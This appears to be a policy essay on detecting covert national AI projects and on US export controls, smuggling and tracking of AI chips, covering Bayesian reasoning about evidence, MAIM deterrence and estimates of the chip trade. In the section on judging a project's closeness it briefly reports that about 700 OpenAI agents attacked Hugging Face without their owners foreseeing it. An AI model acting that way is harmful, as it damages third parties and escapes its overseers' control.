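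People who work on a project can reveal what photographs can't, including its purpose. Intelligence services can recruit them, and governments can offer rewards to whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. It paid three people $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which the bank settled for $415 million in 2016. An engineer on a secret state project risks prison or worse and may not be able to leave the country, so the offer of a reward may not tempt many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

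Isolating a project's staff makes it harder to recruit informants among them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how workers at Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory, lived in a closed community on site. The physicist Klaus Fuchs nevertheless passed details of the plutonium bomb from there to the Soviet Union. Human sources can also lie, repeat gossip or misunderstand their own project. A secretive but innocent company with an angry former employee can look much like a covert programme.

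Changes in researchers' careers are another clue. Well-known scientists may stop publishing, leave for an unfamiliar employer or move together to a remote town. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Such changes would be weaker evidence of a hidden AI project today, because companies also keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and researchers change jobs for money. People who join a project straight from university would also go unnoticed, because they have no public record.

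Intercepted messages and hacked computers can reveal plans, budgets and a model's test results. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes how intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. Encryption and isolated networks limit what outsiders can collect. The information they do collect may mislead them, because managers exaggerate their progress to superiors and a code name may refer to an ordinary product.

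*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise and make human sources more important. That is plausible, though AI should also help analysts sort through what they collect.

### Adding up the signs

Since every sign has innocent explanations, analysts have to combine several. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It starts with the odds that a project exists and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sign:

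new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if a project exists ÷ chance of the sign if none exists)

Suppose analysts start with a 10% probability that a country has a hidden project, or odds of 1 to 9. They then see five signs, each three times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, to 243 to 9, or 27 to 1. That is a probability of about 96%.

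But the signs may not be independent. A hot roof, a flat power demand, a new substation and an order for chillers all come from the same large electrical load, and a cryptocurrency mine could produce all of them. If the fifth sign came from a human source, the analysts have closer to two independent signs than five. The odds then grow only by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. A government that overlooked the correlation would be nearly certain.

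The absence of signs is evidence against a project, but its strength depends on how likely analysts were to see any signs if the project existed. Suppose that analysts see each sign 60% of the time when a project exists and 20% of the time when none does. They then fail to see it 40% of the time with a project and 80% of the time without one, so each absence halves the odds that a project exists. With poor sensors, the figures might be 6% and 2%. Seeing a sign would still triple the odds, but not seeing one would hardly change them, because analysts would probably not have seen it even if a project existed.

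| Chance of each sign with a project | Chance without one | What analysts see | Probability of a project, five independent signs | Probability if they count as two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | All the signs | 96% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | None of them | 0.3% | 3% |
| 6% | 2% | None of them | 8% | 9% |

A failed search therefore greatly lowers the probability that a hidden project exists if the sensors are good, but barely changes it if they are bad. If the owners hide a project so well that the signs appear no more often than they would without it, the probability stays at 10%.

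Silence can also be suspicious, but only if it is more likely when a project exists than when none does. The missing papers that Flyorov noticed met that test because physicists had been publishing eagerly until then. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the Chinese military complex he discusses, and adds that a covert programme would hide such evidence. This explains why a secret project might leave no trace, but it gives no reason to think that one exists, since an ordinary command centre would also show no AI computing.

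### How long weapons programmes stayed hidden

Hidden nuclear and biological weapons programmes offer the best available comparison, though they resemble AI projects only in part.

| Case | Work began | Outsiders learned the main facts | Delay | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | About 16 years | A defector |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | About nine years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
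| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | About six years | Photographs from inside |
| Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003 | No active programme | 2004 | More than a year after the invasion | Searches under occupation |

Iraq hid its uranium enrichment work even though international inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. The inspectors saw the declared buildings, while secret work went on elsewhere at the site. One of Iraq's methods used huge electromagnets to enrich uranium. Western analysts were mostly not looking for this method, because the United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. The scale of Iraq's work with it became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had to accept far more intrusive inspections.

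That surprise helps to explain why American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. His story circulated in about a hundred intelligence reports, which together should have counted as only one piece of doubtful evidence. Many analysts had started out thinking that Iraq very probably had weapons, and they let almost nothing lower that estimate. When United Nations inspectors found no weapons in the months before the war, these analysts took this to mean that Iraq was hiding them well.

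The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. It was an enormous organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug and biotechnology business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute went on for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described its secret weapons work. Until then, outsiders could photograph the buildings but had no one to tell them what happened inside.

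American analysts had noticed a building in Syria in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside that showed a reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September. American officials later said they had high confidence that it was a reactor but only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

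Four well-known cases cannot give a reliable average, and they exclude programmes that nobody ever found. An AI project may also be easier to spot, since it needs large numbers of chips from a few suppliers. But even six years would be a very long delay in AI, where Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so an intelligence service that matched its nuclear record would find a dangerous project long after it became dangerous.

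### What runs inside

A state can run a secret project in a data centre that others already know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres and hidden uses of known data centres as separate problems. Finding every data centre would solve only the first. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a case of the second, in which a Chinese laboratory keeps a very capable model within the company and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

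Even at open commercial sites, it can be hard to tell who uses the chips. Epoch AI has estimated the power, cost and chip types of Google's Omaha data centre, but it labels Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user. Its researchers warn in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site might not show who uses it, or how much.

Detailed power measurements might reveal more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether fluctuations in a site's electricity demand can expose a training run that the operator tries to disguise. The test divides the readings into short periods and accepts false alarms in 1% of them. Some disguised runs set off the alarm only several times as often, so one alarm would prove little, but the excess becomes clear over a long run. Other disguised runs looked so much like permitted work that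 the test would not flag them however long the monitoring lasted. The method also needs precise readings from the site, which a hostile government is unlikely to provide without an agreement on inspections.

### How close the project is, and Arnold's objection

An intelligence service that knows a laboratory is training a large model still has to judge what the model will be able to do. Sometimes even the owners do not know. OpenAI had full access to its own agents but did not foresee that about 700 of them would attack Hugging Face.

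Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The proposal focuses mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that makes such a threat has to notice when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can count on noticing this, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers MAIM's central weakness.

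His first reason is that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Analysts can therefore misjudge a rival's progress even when the rival is a known company that releases its models publicly, as DeepSeek was.

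Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden jumps, perhaps too fast for spies to report and governments to respond. The work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who checks a rival's progress could steal the results. Each side might feed the other false information to appear further behind than it is.

These problems could lead to two kinds of mistake. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead. A simple rule shows how the fear of being too late pushes a government towards attack. It should attack when

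q × M > (1 − q) × W

Here q is the probability that the project is dangerous, M is the harm from leaving a dangerous project alone, and W is the harm from attacking a harmless one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should attack only if q exceeds 50%. If leaving a dangerous project alone is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The analysts in the earlier example started at 10%, so any further suspicion would justify an attack. Arnold fears that each side will understand this about the other and try to strike first.

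Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of the problem. Arnold reports that they want states to get better at telling "destabilizing AI projects" from acceptable uses, and think cyber espionage against a rival project would be relatively easy. They also expect AI tools to help with verification once development needs fewer central resources. Arnold answers that those tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

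One can also reply that deterrence does not require perfect observation. A government only has to believe that racing makes sabotage considerably more likely than holding back would. The condition is

gain from racing < loss from sabotage × (chance of sabotage if it races − chance if it holds back)

If a state has a 60% chance of being punished when it runs a hidden project and a 20% chance when it holds back, the difference is 40 percentage points, and a loss more than 2.5 times the gain is enough to deter it. Deterrence would then work even though the watcher is wrong quite often. But if a state that holds back faces the same 60% chance because its rival cannot tell the difference, no threat can deter it. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as much as missed projects do.

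Arnold's objection is therefore very strong if a breakthrough comes suddenly and leaves no time to react, but weaker if the build-up is long and takes place at sites that both sides already watch. He does not reject MAIM outright, but wants states to track algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips, and to agree on clear thresholds for action.

### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most specific recent estimate of how much AI computing power a country could hide. The estimate is for a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips under joint monitoring. According to a comment quoting the estimate on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it started diverting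 chips a year before the agreement. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that both sides work competently.

Even a small share can be a lot of computing power. Commenters on the post give the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection, which is close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped to write the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is an estimate of how long the search for it could safely take. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long the search would actually take. According to the post itself, the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain about them.

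Koopmanschap and Barten use chip records to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They exclude chips whose owners investigators could probably trace, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. They think a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to achieve, but they cannot rule it out.

Governments reveal little about how well they can monitor AI projects. In May 2025 The Washington Times (2025) quoted a member of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, who said of China's AI developers that he would "assume that their best is behind the curtain". That is a cautious assumption and doesn't show what American agencies can see. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies set up processes to find out the scale and locations of chip smuggling, which suggests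 that existing arrangements were inadequate. Classified monitoring may be much better than anything public, or it may be as mistaken as it was about Iraq.

Two technical trends are likely to make hidden projects harder to find. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, and *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind that greatly reduces the data those sites have to exchange. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Both trends move dangerous projects towards sites too small to find with satellites and power records.

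For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does. If every new chip went to a monitored site, hidden stocks of chips could not grow, so inspectors would have to search for them only once, at the start of an agreement.

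## Controlling and tracing AI chips

No government yet ensures that every new AI chip goes to a monitored site. Since 2022 the United States has pursued the narrower goal of keeping the most powerful chips out of China. It has changed its rules almost every year, and smugglers have kept evading them. In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring American companies to trace the chips they export.

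### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier to control than trained models, which are files that can be copied, or training methods, which spread whenever a researcher publishes a paper or changes jobs. Chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a frontier project needs many thousands of them. Few companies can make them. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan produce them with machines from a handful of suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American rules can apply even to chips that never enter the United States, because they are made using American designs and technology.

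Controls are much less effective on ordinary chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the world buys nearly a trillion chips a year, most of them cheap parts for cars, appliances and medical devices. A Ukrainian government agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them of American origin, despite a near-total ban on sales to Russia. AI processors are a tiny share of all chips sold and have far fewer buyers.

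Chinese developers have also depended heavily on foreign hardware. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), developers working only in China had produced 22 notable models with known training hardware by 2025 and had trained just two of them on Chinese chips.

### What China may buy

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. That October the Commerce Department extended the controls to all chips above certain performance levels. The department said it wanted to deny China computing power for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence and surveillance.

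A performance limit encourages companies to design products that fall just below it. After the department tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia sold China a weaker chip that complied, called the H20. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the department began requiring a licence for it. A few months later the Trump administration allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China* reports that the Chinese government then told its companies not to use the H20, citing security concerns.

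In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which the think tank Institute for Progress rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval To Sell H200 AI Chips In China*, the chips would go from Taiwan to the United States for inspection and a 25% government charge, and then to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule had officials review each licence application case by case instead of presuming they would refuse it.

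Companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures on 19 November 2026. The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

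Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that sellers had delivered none by May 2026, and that a Commerce official said in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren still told a hearing in December that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She appears to have counted approvals as sales.

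In early December 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully buy weaker chips. It could also buy an H200 or MI325X if the Commerce Department approved the order and the seller was willing to ship. It could not lawfully buy a Blackwell or Rubin chip.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Diversion usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a permitted country buys servers, and someone then moves them to China, often through further owners. The intermediaries CNAS describes are either shell companies that buy small lots from resellers or operating cloud companies that buy in bulk and re-export part of the stock. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the leak was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

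Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of the total. It combines two separate estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful channels and the other on chips on sale in China.

The first estimate covers cases that prosecutors or journalists publicly alleged for 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI rounds to nearly 300,000. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases that no court has decided, one concerning servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other concerning purchases by the Singapore company Megaspeed.

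The researchers then allowed for false or exaggerated claims and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

total smuggled ≈ alleged total × share that is true ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumed that reports in general are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If a quarter of smuggling becomes public, the true total is four times that, or roughly 610,000. That figure is a hand calculation. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value from each input's range, gave a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

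The detection rate of a quarter is the weakest figure in the calculation. The researchers drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. They argue that smuggling at this scale is easier to detect than most illicit trade, since catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier deals. This is reasonable, but the rate is still based on analogy rather than measurement. The report also gives two ranges for it, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. In the hand calculation, a rate of 10% implies about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 60% implies 255,000 and 80% implies 191,000, so the discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate.

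The estimate from the Chinese market multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. The researchers also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, because some buyers arrange their own imports, which raises the total in this example to about 146,000. Over both years, assuming much larger sellers during the H20 ban, the simulation gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

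Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the first, and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the higher of the two estimates because both have long upper tails, which raise the median when draws are averaged. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the two methods make independent errors, but they share some evidence, as five of the 12 alleged cases are used in both.

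CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers relied on press reports and on 132 Chinese online listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 chips for the same year. The estimates differ more in computing power, with Epoch AI's equivalent to 159,000 H100s and CNAS's to 103,000, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were recent models. The similar chip counts give less support than two independent estimates would, because Epoch AI modelled its market estimate on the one from CNAS and both organisations used some of the same news stories.

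If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That implies a total of around 1.9 million H100-equivalents, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An American rule of November 2026 requires the operators of those rented chips to identify certain end users. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, though more memory, so 880,000 approved H200s and MI325Xs would have added more computing power in six months of licences than smugglers probably delivered in two years.

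### What has come of the prosecutions

The confirmed cases are small. CyberScoop reports that a Texas man named Hsu pleaded guilty in a case involving the company Hao Global. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case and notes that, according to the plea deal, they are believed to have reached China. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a federal court in California sentenced a defendant in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

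The Justice Department has charged two people in California with illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. It has also charged four people over a scheme run from Florida. Prosecutors allege that 400 older A100 chips reached China through the scheme and that investigators stopped two further shipments.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over a failed plan to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Gerut, one of them allegedly placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips. The order failed because of a company's compliance checks, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. The case is some evidence that sellers can stop suspicious orders, although successful smugglers don't leave a comparable record of the checks they passed.

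In the largest case, also from March 2026, prosecutors accuse a Supermicro co-founder and two others of routing $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, from which most allegedly went on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and no longer works at Supermicro, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating.

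Megaspeed has not been charged. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's machines. These figures come from investigative reporting, which Epoch AI treats as weaker evidence than an indictment, so its range for the case starts at zero. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed that they were still investigating. Singapore's authorities questioned a former executive but did not find enough evidence to charge her. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

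At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that some of Nvidia's inspections had been blocked. He also acknowledged learning of the federal investigation "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025. Whatever the investigators conclude, the delay shows that a seller can keep supplying a customer for months after learning that the customer is under investigation.

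In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), though Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. The prosecutors allege that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China and that another 56 never left Taiwan. They are seeking the five-year maximum sentence for four defendants. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold about 600 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

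The US government has collected large sums, but mostly for other offences. Gerut puts semiconductor penalties and forfeitures related to China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. Two companies accounted for $347 million of that, one for shipping chipmaking equipment and the other for transferring chip-design technology.

### What a smuggler stands to gain

One deal in Epoch AI's list involved about 2,000 chips, worth around $50 million at the manufacturer's price, which sold in China for $103 million. If the trader simply loses the $50 million when caught, the expected gain is

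(1 − q) × $53 million − q × $50 million

where q is the chance of being caught in time to lose the outlay. At q = 25% this comes to about $27 million. The trader breaks even at q = 53 ÷ 103, or about 51%. Shipping costs, bribes and brokers' fees would lower the gain, and the calculation leaves out prison, which many traders would fear more than a lost shipment.

Another deal on the list had a much smaller margin, with $180 million of hardware selling for $230 million. At the same risk, that deal would lose money on average.

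| Deal | Expected gain at a 25% risk | Risk at which the deal stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Bought for $50 million, sold for $103 million | $27 million | 51% |
| The same deal, with a $100 million fine if caught | $2 million | 26% |
| Bought for $180 million, sold for $230 million | −$7.5 million | 22% |

The fine in the middle row is twice the value of the goods. The US government also used that proportion in February 2026, when it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million over shipments worth $126 million. The threat of a fine deters established firms like Applied Materials, which could pay, but it hardly deters the intermediaries they sell to, because a shell company with no assets would just disappear.

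The 25% in the table also probably overstates a trader's risk of losing a given shipment. It is based on Epoch AI's guess about how much smuggling ever comes to light, which includes deals that investigators discover long after the chips have arrived and the trader has spent the money. But the risk accumulates over repeated deals. If the chance of being caught is 10% per deal, a trader has a 65% chance of being caught at least once in ten deals.

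People in China who resell the chips face even less risk, since the trade is legal there. American prosecutors can mostly reach only those who work in or travel to countries that cooperate with the United States.

The price of AI chips in China is a useful sign of how well the controls work. In the two deals above, buyers paid 28% and 106% more than the manufacturer's price. Leaky controls therefore resemble a tax, because a rich company can still get chips but can't afford as many. A falling premium would suggest that the controls were failing, while a rising one would suggest that chips were getting harder to smuggle, unless demand had risen too. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage then.

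### Inspections

The simplest remedy is to inspect the servers in person. Taiwanese prosecutors say staff were required to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers. By their account, this did not prevent the smuggling because the Nvidia manager responsible for releasing the B300s was part of the scheme. Epoch AI's list also includes a $120 million order whose size triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia to check the installation. Inspecting machines on installation day gives little assurance of where they will be a month later.

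Repeated random checks would be much stronger. Suppose that auditors pick n chips at random from the sales records and ask to see each one. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the auditors will notice with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a customer had lost 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or 37%, auditors who checked ten at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% were missing, they would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance. Both samples are small for a site that holds tens of thousands of chips. Getting access without warning is harder, but auditors need it so that the customer can't borrow machines or move them between sites before the visit.

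Export controls also need staff to check compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had a budget of $191 million in 2025. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million, more than double the $55 million that BIS spent on enforcement in a year. Congress has since approved another $44 million. For 2027 the administration wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export control workforce.

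CNAS also proposes requiring sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner abroad. Inspectors currently have to reconstruct a chip's history of exports and owners after something goes wrong. A register of these notifications would give auditors the list they need for random checks, and a missing entry would be a reason to investigate. CNAS also proposes letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

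### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also report where it is. In one method a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature made from a secret key inside the hardware. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

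If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Signals in real cables travel more slowly and take detours, so the true distance is shorter. The method needs no satellite receiver, which would often fail inside a data centre.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is in China. A smuggler's easiest response is therefore to keep the chip offline. But chips also go silent for innocent reasons, such as faults, storage or networks that owners isolate for security. Suppose a company exports a million chips, and smugglers take 3%, all of which go silent. If 5% of the rest are also silent, only 38% of the silent chips will be smuggled. Inspectors would still have to visit, but they would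 have 78,500 chips to ask about instead of a million, and they would know who had bought each one.

The test fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then respond in the chip's place. It also can't recover chips already in China, most of which would never get the necessary software.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking of AI chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors a bill to require it, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

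Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, the company announced that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This is an improvement for customers who comply. But Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the tool, and the requirement covers only specialised AI cloud companies. A machine moved from such a company to China will presumably stop reporting.

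Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would give the tracking a legal basis. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could require location signals or accept inventories and inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a version that a House committee passed in March 2026 because it refers to "periodic" audits and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as not deeply researched, but the point about audits is sound, because the sampling calculation above no longer holds if customers know when the auditors are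 coming.

The bill gained support in November 2026, after Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Huang says he does not believe she was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegation unfounded. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

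### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Huang argues that export controls defeat their own purpose. He says selling to China would keep its developers on American technology, while blocking sales gives Chinese rivals such as Huawei the customers and money to catch up. He has complained that a $50 billion market is "effectively closed to U.S. industry". Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but David Sacks also made it as the White House's adviser on AI, saying in January 2025 that the United States would have lost if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years.

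Other American officials and experts doubt that China would stay dependent. In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), the former national security official Stewart Baker calls the idea "a delusion". He expects China to build its own industry as fast as it can, whatever Washington allows. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, likewise expects Beijing to pursue independence from Western chips.

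Beijing's behaviour fits their view better. It discouraged its companies from using the H20 when they were free to buy it. When Trump approved the H200, Chinese regulators considered limiting imports and requiring buyers to also invest in domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If the Chinese government reserves part of the market for Huawei whether or not foreign chips are available, foreign sales mostly add to China's computing power and do little to weaken Huawei. The H200 decision might have tested this, but too few chips arrived.

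The controls have probably stimulated Chinese chipmaking to some extent. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies intensified their work after the first bans in 2022 and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress, though it was still behind Nvidia's chips. This doesn't show that the controls failed. They slow China for as long as

imports prevented > extra domestic chips that the controls cause

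with both sides measured in computing power. At the end of 2025 the left side was probably larger. China needed more chips than its own firms could supply, and the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best, was at least a generation ahead of Chinese designs on paper. The 880,000 approved chips alone would have increased China's computing power by nearly half. It is hard to see how the loss of those sales could have led Chinese factories to make as much extra capacity within the same year.

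Over ten years the balance could reverse, because factories built in response to the controls will keep producing chips. Nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls, so the long-run effect is a matter of judgement. A government that expects dangerous AI within three years should value an early delay highly, even if that delay leaves China with a stronger chip industry in 2035. Huang's argument is stronger if a government expects decades of ordinary competition.

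China also objects to chip controls on principle. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of harming global supply chains. China can also retaliate by withholding its own exports. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for many products.

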